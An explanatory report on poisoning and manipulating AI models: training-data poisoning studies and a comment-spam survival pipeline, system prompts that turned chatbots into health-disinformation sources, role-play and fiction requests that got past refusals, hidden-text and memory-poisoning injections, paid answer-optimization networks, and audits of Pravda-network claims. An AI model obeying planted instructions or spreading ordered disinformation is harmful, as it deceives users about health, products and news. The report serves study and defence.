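In a 2025 study in Nature Medicine, Alber and colleagues at New York University put medical misinformation into a popular training dataset and trained models on the result. Replacing 0.001% of the data raised the share of harmful answers to adversarial questions by 4.8%, according to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports that the misinformation amounted to about 2,000 articles, which cost about $5 to generate.

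The rise is modest, but common language benchmarks did not reveal it, because the poisoned models scored as well as clean ones. The team's safeguard compared a model's answers with a database of established medical relationships. It caught 91.9% of the harmful answers, and 81.3% of the answers it flagged were harmful.

Anyone with a copy of an open model can also alter it directly. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* describes inserting false biomedical facts by changing 1.1% of a model's parameters, without harming its performance on other medical tasks. The manipulator would then have to persuade people to use the altered copy.

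### When the fact comes back but the damage stays

Developers who discover a planted falsehood can train the model further, either on unrelated text or on the truth. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) tried both and tested whether a correct answer means the model is repaired.

Researchers taught eight models false capitals, such as Berlin for France, using 1,000 statements per country. When asked directly, the models preferred the false capital in 96–100% of comparisons. The researchers then tested the models in a game with eight city cards. Without seeing the cards, the model answered seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France is one of four named cities, and a fixed rule picked the card that best fit the answers. The rule picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than with models trained on true statements. The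 direct questions therefore greatly overstated how often the planted fact would decide the outcome. They also missed some damage, because the rule picked the right card 3 to 26 points less often, and many of the new mistakes were cities that nobody had planted.

Further training on text that left out the affected countries did not remove the false capitals. In one set of runs, answers that began with the false city rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. Training on the true capitals restored direct answers to at least 96% correct. In the game, however, these models picked the right card 10.8% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Models that received the same extra training but had never read the false statements picked it 88.4% of the time.

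That collapse came from runs in which false statements replaced the true ones. When Tian and Rizoiu added false statements without removing the true ones, the repaired models scored 82.7%. The second result is much closer to what an outsider could achieve, because false pages on the web normally sit beside true ones.

Their other test used real misinformation from Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, when Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police had in fact taken legal action against 183 people for fire-related matters of all kinds, and charged 24 over deliberately lit fires. The researchers trained a Qwen3.5 model on the posts, corrected versions of them, or neutral text, then asked it for summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires.

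After reading the false posts, the model wrote in 15 of 36 answers that people had been arrested for arson, compared with 3 after the corrected posts and 1 after neutral text. Most of the questions had not mentioned arson. Only 7 of the 15 answers gave the false number, 183, so a fact-checker who searched for it would have missed more than half of them. Other answers gave 133, 18 or 13.

To find out which part of the posts caused the false claim, the researchers rewrote them with each combination of number and wording. Posts with the phrase "arrests for arson" led to the false claim in 58% of answers even when they gave the correct number, 24, while posts that gave 183 but described the charges accurately never led to it. A bank rumour could have a similar effect, in that the model might omit the amount supposedly withdrawn but still describe a run on deposits. But the bushfire test covers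 only one story and one small research model, with three training runs for each version.

### From a comment box to a training set

In all these experiments, the researchers put the false text straight into the training data and chose the amount. A stranger on the web controls neither. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, offer the best estimate of what happens to that stranger's text. They followed comments on ordinary websites through the steps that developers use to turn web pages into training data:

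P(included) = P(page takes comments) × P(comment extracted) × P(page passes filters)

To avoid polluting real sites, they inserted their comments into saved copies of pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use. They then ran the pages through the published filters of Dolma 3, an open training dataset. The numbers below apply their rates to a million crawled pages.

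| Step | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Page has a comment section | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| Text extraction keeps the comment | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| Page passes rules on length, repetition and symbols | 28.8% | 7,000 |
| Page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% | 2,800 |
| Page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 1,300 |

About 0.13% of attempts to plant text in training data through web comments succeed. Graf and colleagues note that 0.13% of Common Crawl is more than Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3, but reaching that amount would take a comment on every page in the archive that accepts comments. They estimate that a smaller campaign to get 250 documents into the data would take attempts on about 190,000 pages. A manipulator who skipped pages without a comment box would need to post only about 6,500 comments, if the crawler visits those pages and the sites don't block or delete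 the posts. The researchers could not test spam protection, so the number needed is probably higher.

Text in automated advertisements never reached the training data because the crawler saves the page before the advertisements load. A publisher with its own sites, such as the Pravda network, doesn't need to post in comment sections, but its text still has to pass the filters.

Graf and colleagues then tested how surviving comments affect models. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text containing short exchanges that favoured one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault or Boeing over Airbus. The scores measure how often a model preferred the promoted company. A model with no preference would score about 50%.

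| 1.3-billion-parameter model | No planted text | 0.001% of tokens | 0.01% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before assistant training | 52.5% | 63.7% | 71.2% | 71.5% |
| After assistant training | 51.3% | 53.6% | 54.6% | 54.0% |

Even the smallest dose changed the raw model's preference by 11 points. Most of the change disappeared after instruction tuning, the training on example conversations that makes a model answer like an assistant. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect at the highest dose and the largest kept under 15%. Comments without labels such as "Q:" and "A:", which look most like what people really write, had no measurable effect on the largest model after instruction tuning.

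Even the smallest dose is a lot for an outsider to supply. The 1.3-billion-parameter model was trained on about 52 billion tokens, and 0.001% of that is 520,000 tokens, or very roughly 10,000 short comments. At the survival rates above, a manipulator would have to post about 250,000 comments to move the finished assistant by about 2 points.

A commercial model is trained on far more text, and it is uncertain whether shifting its answers would take a proportionally larger campaign. Graf's figures suggest that it might not. About 260,000 planted tokens shifted the 65-million-parameter model by 9.5 points before assistant training, and about 284,000 shifted the 709-million-parameter model by 11.1 points, although the larger model was trained on eleven times as much text. This resembles Souly's finding that the number of documents matters more than their share. But brand preferences are easy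 to shift because the models had hardly any to begin with, and Churina's results suggest that a model's answer about an established fact depends more on the balance between true and false statements.

The false facts Tian and Rizoiu planted lasted better than the preferences Graf and colleagues planted, probably in part because their methods differed. Tian and Rizoiu added concentrated false data to models that had already finished their main training, while Graf and colleagues scattered theirs throughout the main training. An outsider's text would normally be scattered too. Comment spam therefore seems unlikely to be worth the effort for a manipulator trying to change what a large commercial assistant says about a well-known subject. It has a better chance of working on obscure subjects and, as Graf and colleagues warn, in languages with little text online, because a campaign can make up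 a larger share of the relevant training data. Commercial developers do not publish their filters, which may be stricter or looser than Dolma 3's.

Manipulators can also hide instructions in documents that an AI tool retrieves, which is faster than poisoning its training data. According to the medical review *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, these instructions are often the more pressing risk for tools that search the web.

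### Chatbots with orders to lie

A hostile system prompt works immediately, without any training of the model. Many companies sell access to their models through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer build a chatbot and write its system prompt. In *Assessing the System-Instruction Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models to Malicious Conversion* (Annals of Internal Medicine, 2025), Modi, Menz and colleagues tested whether a customer could use the APIs of five models to turn them into sources of health disinformation.

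The researchers used a system prompt to instruct each model to answer health questions incorrectly, in a formal and scientific tone. They then asked ten ordinary questions, each twice.

| Model | False answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 20 of 20 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google) | 20 of 20 |
| Llama 3.2-90B Vision (Meta) | 20 of 20 |
| Grok Beta (xAI) | 20 of 20 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 8 of 20 |

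The answers included claims that HIV spreads through the air, that garlic can replace antibiotics and that certain diets cure cancer. Cyprus Mail's *It's too easy to make AI chatbots lie about health information* (2025) reported that some answers cited invented articles in real medical journals. Four of the five models always complied and one usually refused, which produced the overall figure of 88%. In a statement from the University of South Australia (2025), one of the researchers took this partial resistance as proof that effective safeguards are technically possible.

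The team also looked at public chatbots in OpenAI's GPT Store, where users share customised versions of ChatGPT. RT Magazine's *AI Chatbot Safeguards Fail to Stop Health Disinformation* reports that these chatbots gave disinformation 97% of the time. The researchers had searched for chatbots that seemed to spread disinformation, so this is not a rate for the store as a whole.

The 88% figure applies only after someone has built a dishonest chatbot and attracted users to it, or has used inside access to change an established one, as happened with Grok. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent (2026)*, a study of manipulative behaviour by leading models, likewise found the most extreme rates only when instructions explicitly permitted manipulation, which system prompts in real products typically don't do.

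All five models are now old, and no repeat of the test on 2026 models appears to have been published. The same group tested newer models in a different way in *Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms* (Modi, Alex and colleagues, 2026). In November 2025, the researchers used the ordinary consumer apps and typed their requests as users. They asked for disinformation directly, asked the chatbot to play a character, or asked for disinformation as fiction, with 30 prompts of each type.

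| App and model | Direct request | Playing a character | As fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.1) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude (Sonnet 4.5) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini (3.0 Pro) | 0% | 100% | 93% |
| Copilot (GPT-5) | 47% | 70% | 83% |
| Meta AI (Llama 4) | 47% | 93% | 80% |
| Grok (Grok 4) | 63% | 33% | 83% |

Gemini refused every direct request but complied with nearly all the disguised ones, so using only one type of test can mislead. Copilot had refused all the direct requests in a 2023 test, so newer models do not always have better safeguards. Because these prompts came from the user, the zeros for ChatGPT and Claude do not show that their underlying models would resist a hostile system prompt, which carries more authority than a user's.

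### A propaganda site before and after AI

Most evidence about AI propaganda written on request comes from researchers who write the prompts themselves. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025), a study in PNAS Nexus, instead uses nearly every article from a real operation that switched to AI partway through. DCWeekly.org, part of a Russian influence campaign, posed as an American news outlet with invented journalists. Its planted stories included a false report that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people, including members of the US Congress, repeated it on social media.

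Most of the site's articles were there only to keep such invented stories from standing out. Until September 2023, its operators copied these articles almost word for word from other outlets, chiefly The Gateway Pundit, an American site, and the Russian state broadcaster RT. On 20 September they began using OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite news stories with a political slant. The date is known because the operators forgot to delete some of the model's notes. One published article ended with a reminder that its tone was critical of American support for the war. Other notes showed that the operators also used AI to score stories for importance, presumably to choose which ones to rewrite.

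The researchers analysed 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. Daily output rose to 2.4 times its level in the site's busier earlier months. This comparison leaves out a slump just before the switch, which would have made the increase look larger. A measure of topic variety within articles also rose, from 0.29 to 0.45, and coverage of guns and crime increased even after the researchers allowed for news from Ukraine and Israel. AI let the operators draw on mainstream and Russian-language sources, because it could translate a story and add the slant in one step.

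To test persuasiveness, the researchers showed American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the switch to AI and ten after, and analysed 880 responses. Articles from both periods substantially increased agreement with their main claim. The increase was slightly larger for the older articles, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods. AI let the operators produce more than twice as much propaganda without a detectable loss of persuasiveness or credibility, using a model that is now several generations old.

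The operators may have changed other things at the same time, such as staff or budget, so AI may not explain the whole increase. More output does not guarantee more readers. According to CyberScoop, Meta's analysts reported that real users on Meta's platforms did little to amplify the fake news outlets of Doppelganger, another Russian campaign that experimented with AI. Retrieval poisoning depends less on human readers, because an AI tool's search can still return a page that nobody visits. Wack and colleagues did not test whether any chatbot repeated DCWeekly's stories.

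## Cases found in products people use

Evidence from live products comes from staged demonstrations or from traces of real attempts at manipulation. In a demonstration, a journalist or researcher plants a falsehood and checks whether a public AI tool repeats it. In a real attempt, someone else plants the falsehood, usually to sell something, and investigators find out later. Investigators can't learn from demonstrations how often people attempt manipulation in earnest, and they can seldom tell from the traces of real attempts whether any answer changed.

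### Invented champions and an impossible wristband

The Guardian ran an early test in December 2024, soon after OpenAI added web search to ChatGPT. The newspaper built a fake product page for a camera and asked ChatGPT whether the camera was worth buying. Without hidden text on the page, the answer was favourable but balanced. When hidden text told ChatGPT to review the camera favourably, the answer became entirely positive, even if the visible reviews were bad. Hidden praise also made the answer more favourable when it included no instruction.

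In February 2026 Thomas Germain, a BBC technology journalist, manipulated AI answers without using hidden text. Acting on a tip from Lily Ray, a search consultant, Germain spent about 20 minutes writing "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" for a personal website. According to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*, the page ranked Germain first, with 7.5 hot dogs eaten at the 2026 South Dakota Hot Dog International, an event that doesn't exist. Within 24 hours ChatGPT, the Gemini app and Google's AI Overviews were repeating the claim, with Gemini copying it almost word for word. Anthropic's Claude did not repeat it. Some answers noted that the page might be a joke, so Germain added the words "this is not satire". Germain reported that the tools then seemed to take the page more seriously for a while, an impression based on a handful of replies.

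Nobody else had written about the subject, so no other page contradicted Germain's. Hardly anyone had searched for it either, so almost no real users would have seen the false answer. A manipulator with something to sell needs a subject that many people ask about and few reliable sources cover.

Being first also seems to help a false claim. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published an article claiming she had won a later contest in Paris, but the chatbot still named Germain as champion. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain guessed that the BBC's article and several blog posts had strengthened the original claim, even though the BBC article called it false.

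The trick still worked after the BBC exposed it, though not for hot dogs. When Gizmodo repeated the question, Google's Overview answered that no prominent tech journalist was known for competitive hot-dog eating. Asked for real data, ChatGPT called the story misinformation. Germain had also published a page about invented traffic police who excelled at hula-hooping. When the host searched for that subject during the Scientific American interview, Google's Overview described two of the officers as real. Google had apparently corrected the hot-dog answer without fixing the underlying weakness.

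In October, Southern (2026) reported on a test in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*. Researchers posted about an invented concept on sites that AI search tools often cite, and four tools cited it within a week. Their posts on other topics mostly failed.

China's state broadcaster, CCTV, staged the best-known demonstration of commercial manipulation for its consumer-rights gala on 15 March 2026. An industry insider made up a wristband called the Apollo-9, with "quantum entanglement sensing" and "black hole-level battery life". The insider entered these features into Liqing, a program that anyone could buy online, and it generated more than ten promotional articles. *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning* (Cheng, 2026) reports that two leading Chinese models began recommending the wristband within hours of the articles being uploaded. China Media Project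 (2026), a research group, adds that several platforms were recommending it three days later.

This test resembles real use more than Germain's does because, although the Apollo-9 wristband was fake, the software was a commercial product with paying customers. The Star's *When ‘poisoned’ AI chatbots recommend fake products to Chinese consumers* (2026) reports that some users still received the recommendation a day after the broadcast, although most chatbots later stated that the wristband wasn't real.

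### A button that leaves a note behind

Microsoft's February 2026 report on what it calls "AI Recommendation Poisoning" describes memory poisoning in real use. The "Summarize with AI" buttons in the report rely on an ordinary feature of web links, which can carry text along with an address. Most major assistants put that text straight into the box where the user would type.

If the assistant follows the instruction to remember the site, it saves a note alongside the user's real preferences, such as short answers, and uses the note in later conversations. Suppose the bank's customer clicked such a button on a financial blog in March. When the rumour about the bank starts in May, the assistant already has a note recommending that blog, and the customer has probably forgotten the click.

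The 50 requests that Microsoft's researchers found in email links came from 31 real businesses in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health, legal services, software, marketing and recipes. One business sold security products. Some requests put whole passages of advertising copy into the assistant's memory. Another promoted a web address easily confused with that of a well-known site. The researchers also warn that an assistant told to trust a website may also trust the comments strangers post below its articles.

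These were only attempts, and the researchers did not report how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the note or whether any later answer changed. The report's examples of harm, such as a small business ruined by bad advice on cryptocurrency, are hypothetical. The true number of attempts was probably higher, because a search of email links misses any button whose link nobody emailed. Microsoft sells security software that can look for these links, which gives it a commercial reason to publicise the problem.

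Microsoft's defenses in Copilot include filters for known attack wording, separation of the user's instructions from outside content, and a settings page where users can read and delete saved notes. The researchers could not reproduce some earlier attacks, which suggests that such defenses help, but nobody outside the company can tell how much without success rates from before and after the defenses were added.

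### What the trade sells

Generative engine optimization has become a business with vendors, price lists and guarantees. Beijing Youth Daily's *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026) ("The information contest behind an AI recommendation") describes a typical job. The vendor and client choose which AI platforms and questions to target. The vendor then writes articles about the product and pays to place them. Some go to news sites, because models give established media more weight. Others go to self-publishing accounts, which are cheaper and accept material that news sites reject.

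To prove that the campaign worked, the vendor asks the AI tool the target questions before and after it. If the brand was missing and now appears, the vendor considers the job basically done. This is weak proof because the vendor picks the questions and the tool's answers can change from day to day.

Prices are low enough for small firms. China Media Project cites three-month subscriptions costing 3,600 to 32,800 yuan (about $520 to $4,765). It also cites one provider that claimed more than 200 clients in a year and guaranteed a top-three place on any AI platform. According to Caixin Global (2026), vendors also meet listed companies and their public relations firms before earnings announcements to plan what chatbots will tell investors. They charge about 50,000 yuan a quarter and promise that 80% to 90% of investors who ask an AI about the results will see the tailored version. These guarantees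 are sales claims, but they show what customers want to buy. Some clients also use the services to plant damaging information about competitors.

*How Companies Hijack AI Chatbots* (Phan Nay, 2026) describes a North American campaign that cost about US$80. A consultant issued a press release calling their own new book on search optimization "bestselling", and a distribution service sent it to hundreds of sites, including those of the Associated Press and Yahoo. When another consultant searched for bestselling books on the subject, Google's AI Overview recommended the book and cited copies of the press release.

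### Where marketing becomes deceit

A manufacturer that publishes accurate specifications in a form AI tools can easily read is only marketing its products. A company blog that ranks the company first among its competitors is biased, but visitors can see who wrote it. Chatbot users lose that clue when the chatbot presents the ranking as its own recommendation. Germain cites research in which ChatGPT relied on such self-rankings in roughly 44% of searches for the best product in a category.

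In other cases Germain found, a cannabis gummy brand got an AI tool to repeat its false claim that its products were "free from side effects". AI answers about hair-transplant clinics in Turkey and companies offering gold-backed retirement accounts came straight from press releases promoting the top-ranked firms. Beijing Youth Daily reports that an obscure liquor brand published a ranking placing itself above Moutai and Wuliangye, two of China's most famous spirits. Several AI platforms then included the brand in their top ten.

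An accurate article still misleads readers if its author poses as an independent reviewer and hides the payment, and Chinese law requires advertising to be identifiable as such. Fu Zhong, a former prosecutor quoted by the newspaper, argues that the test for deceit is whether the material contains untrue information, flattering or damaging, but that test is too narrow because it misses such articles.

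Wording alone can sometimes decide a recommendation. In *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026) put 80 invented brands on a public website. Each brand had six versions of one product, with identical specifications and prices within 0.2% of a base price, but different descriptions and customer reviews. The team asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok to rank the six. Versions rewritten with a method called CORE, which repeatedly revises a text based on how a model ranks it, came first for 66% to 76% of brands, compared with about 17% if wording made no difference.

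This was a staged test, and the researchers made manipulation easier by giving the chatbots the links. CORE had also been tuned on ChatGPT's own rankings. When the team gave the same texts directly to Claude, it ranked CORE's versions last on average, so a text tuned to rank well with some models can rank badly with another. CORE's success rate on ChatGPT also depended on the order of the links. It was 74% in one order and 94% in the reverse order.

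The experiment also shows how easily optimization can introduce false claims. One older method improves a page by adding statistics, and an automatic check found that all 80 descriptions it produced contained figures the specifications didn't support. All five methods also rewrote the customer reviews, which would be fraud in a shop with real customers.

### A paid network and the answers that cite it

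*GEOHunter* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence of real use, tracing a paid network in China from its accounts to the AI answers that cite it. The researchers first ordered two articles about a made-up company from a commercial vendor. The accounts that published these articles had also promoted other clients, and searches for those clients' names led to more accounts. To count as part of the network, an account had to promote several clients, share copied titles with another account, or post about a client within a day of at least two other accounts.

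The search found 3,755 accounts on Bilibili, Baijiahao and 360kuai, three platforms where the public can publish. The team analysed 1,985 of them in detail and counted 466,357 promotional articles. The team can be certain of payment only for the two articles it ordered. Software classified the rest, and a human checker agreed with it on 89% of 153 sampled articles.

The accounts posed as news outlets or experts, but those on Bilibili had a median of nine followers. On the main Bilibili accounts, ranked lists answering questions such as "Which liver tablets are best?" grew from 16% of promotions in 2024 to 57% in 2025. Among lesser-known clients, 96% of promotions were for ordinary goods and services, including health products (17%) and financial services (14%). Older search spam in China mostly promoted gambling, counterfeits and unlicensed pharmacies.

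In October 2026, the team asked nine AI tools the kinds of question that the network's articles target. The tools included ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Baidu's Wenxin, and all nine cited the network. The size of its share depends on what counts as a network page:

| What counts | Share of cited pages |
|---|---|
| The author is a known network account | 4.5% |
| The page names the client, or looks like a copy of a network article | 20% |

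The first figure misses copies on sites the researchers didn't search, and the second includes genuine coverage of the clients. Neither applies to AI answers in general, because the team chose questions the network was trying to influence.

On eight of the tools, 52% of answers named the network's client, compared with 68% for a leading brand in the same category. That is high for little-known brands. But the 14 clients in this comparison came from the network's longest and heaviest campaigns, and the researchers had no record of what the tools would have answered without the campaigns, so some of these brands might have appeared anyway.

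One slogan provides better evidence of influence. When the team asked Wenxin to rank makers of road bikes, two of its three answers described a hierarchy of "one king and four queens", with a client of the network as king. On Bilibili alone, the phrase appeared in the titles of 254 articles from 107 accounts. Of the 98 references behind Wenxin's answers, 51 had the brand or the hierarchy in their titles. Wenxin is unlikely to have produced the same odd phrase independently, so the campaign almost certainly shaped those answers. The study did not test whether the bikes deserve the ranking.

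### What the companies and regulators changed

In April 2026, Google told the Verge that it was working to combat the self-promoting lists, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Is Aware Of And Warns Against Self-Serving Listicles* (2026). Its definition of search spam already covered tricks to get content ranked highly, and in May it added "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses", Search Engine Land reports. Google may rank a site that breaks the rules lower or remove it from its results. The same policy bans text hidden from human visitors.

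The BBC followed up that month with a report on similar tactics around medical supplements and retirement finance. Ticong (2026) reports in *Google’s AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages* that Google said the new wording only clarifies rules it already enforced. If so, the rules were in force in February, when Google turned Germain's page into an AI Overview within a day. Ray told the BBC that users should assume they are being manipulated until the systems improve.

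The policy also depends on motive. Google's advice to website owners permits ordinary optimization but forbids making a separate page for every way of phrasing a question if the main purpose is to manipulate rankings or AI answers. It could therefore allow one page and forbid a nearly identical one made for a different purpose.

Outsiders can't easily check how well Google enforces any of this. PPC Land notes that Google completed its March 2026 spam update in a record 19.5 hours without disclosing what kind of spam it targeted. The June update applied the new wording, but Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* points out that Google hadn't explained how it would detect manipulation of AI answers. Penalties on websites do little about a comment planted in a popular Reddit thread, since Google would have to demote a page full of genuine advice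 to remove it. Google's rules apply only to Google Search, so other companies need their own defenses. OpenAI told Germain that it knew about the problem and was working on it.

Chinese companies responded to the CCTV broadcast more defensively. ByteDance told reporters that such systems did not affect its chatbot, Doubao, and Alibaba said they did not affect the core reasoning of its Qwen model. Alibaba's reply does not address the problem, because a model can reason correctly from a planted article and still recommend a product that doesn't exist. Later changes dealt with the sources. Caixin Global reports that Tencent's Yuanbao now has several layers of filtering and that Qwen has an experimental fact-checking feature.

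After the broadcast, China's internet regulator started a campaign against misuse of AI and called malicious marketing of this kind a form of data poisoning. The trade continued, but vendors changed how they described it. Beijing Youth Daily found that by June, vendors that used to offer to influence a model's answers were selling "source management" and more accurate brand recognition. The publicity had also made more people aware of the business. When Tang and colleagues ran their tests seven months after the gala, the network's articles were still reaching AI answers.

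DeepSeek has gone furthest in ranking its sources, according to an official of the China Advertising Association. It relies first on government websites, official brand sites, reports from authoritative institutions and central state media. It can use licensed local and trade media to support a claim, and it treats self-publishing accounts without a news licence as high-risk. This should weaken networks like the one Tang's team traced, although vendors already pay for space on news sites.

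Such a ranking also gives the state more influence over what a chatbot repeats about politics. China Media Project argues that officials have added the real consumer problem of "AI poisoning" to older warnings about hostile foreign ideas, which helps them justify tighter control. A filter that favours central state media can block claims about an imaginary wristband, but not false claims that come from the government.

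## Audits of chatbot answers about the news

Governments also try to influence chatbots in other countries, and the best-studied attempt is Russia's Pravda network. In spring 2025, two teams tested how popular chatbots handled false claims the network had spread. NewsGuard reported that the chatbots repeated the claims in 33% of answers, while an academic team put the figure at 5%. The teams asked different questions and graded the replies by different rules, so both figures can be correct.

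### A network with few readers

The Pravda network started in April 2022, soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, exposed it in February 2024 and found that TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea, administers it. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) describes about 150 sites in dozens of languages, aimed at 49 countries. The sites copy all their material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers.

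The network's sites have few readers. One of the English-language sites averaged 955 visitors a month, and the network's accounts on X had an average of 23 followers. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, concluded in February 2025 that the operators were probably writing for AI models instead of people, and called the tactic LLM grooming. A month earlier, John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow, had told Russian officials that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI".

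Dougan's boast and the lack of readers are evidence of propagandists' aims, but not of their success. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), the academic study behind the 5% figure, points out that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

### Two audits of the same network

NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that Pravda sites had spread between April 2022 and February 2025. Its analysts used a neutral, a leading and a malign prompt for each claim.

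Alyukov's team, writing in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, used fewer prompts but repeated each one many times. On 22 April 2025 the researchers put 13 prompts to ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2 from Manchester and Bern. They ran four separate copies of each chatbot in each city, so every prompt received 32 answers. Five prompts came from NewsGuard's audit, five were about details so obscure that only Pravda sites had covered them, and three were about well-known falsehoods that the press had debunked.

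| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Different prompts | 45 | 13 |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| What counts as false | Repeats the claim as fact, or with only a caution | Confirms the claim |
| False answers | 151 (33.6%) | 21 (5.0%) |
| Answers linking to Pravda | 56 (12.4%) | 34 (8.2%) |

The audits found roughly similar rates of chatbots linking to Pravda. The approximate 95% intervals (the ranges of true rates that fit the counts reasonably well) overlap, at 10–16% for NewsGuard and 6–11% for Alyukov's team. The audits differ mainly in how often they found answers repeating the false claims.

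False answers and links to Pravda often didn't appear together. NewsGuard counted 151 false answers but only 56 answers of any kind that linked to Pravda, so at least 95 of the false ones had no such link. Two of the ten chatbots never show sources, so Pravda pages could have influenced some of their answers without being cited. In the academic audit, Copilot supplied nearly all the Pravda links, while Gemini gave 14 of the 21 false answers. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

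Because Pravda only republishes claims, a chatbot can also pick up the same falsehood from RT, a social media post or any other site that carries it. NewsGuard's 33% therefore measures how often chatbots repeated claims that Pravda had spread, whether or not they got them from Pravda.

The links can do some harm even when the answer is right. Of the 30 answers that linked to Pravda without endorsing the claim, only one identified the site as a source of disinformation. About a third presented Pravda's story as one side of "conflicting reports".

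### Criticisms in both directions

Alyukov and colleagues object that NewsGuard did not publish its full prompts or coding scheme, used obscure prompts designed to get around safety filters, and counted claims even when the chatbots had flagged them as disinformation. The last objection is only partly right. Under NewsGuard's published rules, an answer that classifies a claim as misinformation counts as a debunk, but one that repeats the claim and only urges caution counts as false. That second rule is stricter than the one Alyukov and colleagues use.

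NewsGuard defends its leading and malign prompts as realistic. It also argues in its methodology FAQ that anyone who repeats an audit weeks later will get different results, because reliable reporting has since appeared and the companies have updated their models. NewsGuard says it tests claims in the month they are spreading, but that doesn't fully fit the March audit, which drew on claims going back almost three years. Still, Alyukov's team ran its test nearly seven weeks after NewsGuard published its findings, and the publicity may have led to new corrections online for some of the five prompts the audits shared.

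NewsGuard's own results also changed quickly. According to its *AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025), chatbots failed on Pravda claims 24% of the time in May 2025, counting both false answers and non-answers. The comparable figure from the March audit is 52% (33% false answers and 18% non-answers, with rounding). Either the chatbots had improved a lot in two or three months or the May claims were easier, and the published totals are not enough to tell which.

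The academic audit's 416 answers come from only 13 prompts, so they are good evidence only about those prompts. The usual formula gives an interval of 3–8% around the 5%, but it assumes the answers are independent, so the true uncertainty is larger. The team tested only in English and describes its work as preliminary.

Repeating the prompts revealed inconsistency that NewsGuard could not detect by running each prompt once. Different copies of Gemini given the same prompt disagreed in 17% of cases on whether to support the false claim, compared with 3–4% for the other three chatbots. Two people who ask Gemini the same question on the same day may get opposite answers.

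### Who creates the void

Alyukov's team explains the Pravda links by data voids. All 34 links came from the ten narrow prompts and none from the three well-known falsehoods. The researchers reason that if the network had changed what chatbots generally draw on, its links should have appeared across all kinds of question. NewsGuard's co-chief executive, Crovitz, had already blamed the same gaps in October 2024 in *‘Data Voids’ Cause AI Models to Spread Russian Disinformation*, so the two sides agree on more than one would expect from their headline figures.

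The pattern is good evidence against broad influence, but it doesn't support the paper's subtitle, which attributes the references to "information gaps, not manipulation". An information gap explains why the tool found the planted page, but someone still had to plant it. Retrieval poisoning works best where there is little competition, so successful manipulation would produce the same pattern of links on obscure questions and none on famous ones.

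A propagandist can also create a void by inventing an event, because no reliable outlet will have covered it, at least until a fact-checker notices the story. In early 2025 Storm-1516, a Russian influence operation, staged a video that purported to show Ukrainian soldiers from the Azov battalion burning an effigy of Donald Trump. When NewsGuard asked ten chatbots whether this had happened, four presented it as fact and cited Pravda articles. Using specific names in a false story can also create a void. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, lists a hotel in Cyprus, a villa in Tuscany and a superyacht that false stories claim Zelenskyy bought with stolen Western aid. A search for one of those names together with Zelenskyy's leads to material from the people who made up the purchase.

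Alyukov's team doubts that this possibility applies to Pravda, because a network trying to exploit voids would concentrate on obscure stories, whereas Pravda copies everything. But a network that copies everything will fill the voids that other propagandists create, without having to aim at them.

The researchers argue, more reassuringly, that a chatbot gives a false answer only if a user asks a very specific question about a poorly covered subject and the chatbot's safeguards then fail. Most people will never ask about an effigy, but those who have just seen the video on social media might, and they most need a correct answer.

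Neither audit tested whether training on Pravda's articles has altered the models. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), found the network's content in Common Crawl and signs that language models had absorbed some of it. DFRLab's earlier *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) raised concern that the content could also reach models indirectly, because Wikipedia articles had cited Pravda sites and developers rely heavily on Wikipedia for training.

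Text in Common Crawl still has to pass developers' filters, and some developers deliberately remove the network's content. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a European model whose training data excluded the network's domains. NewsGuard warns that blocking domains isn't enough, because the network keeps adding new ones and the same claims remain available from the outlets it copies.

### Chatbots compared with search engines

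A chatbot's failure rate is more informative when compared with a search engine's, because people who avoid chatbots will often use a search engine instead. In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard tested six chatbots and four search engines with the same 30 questions.

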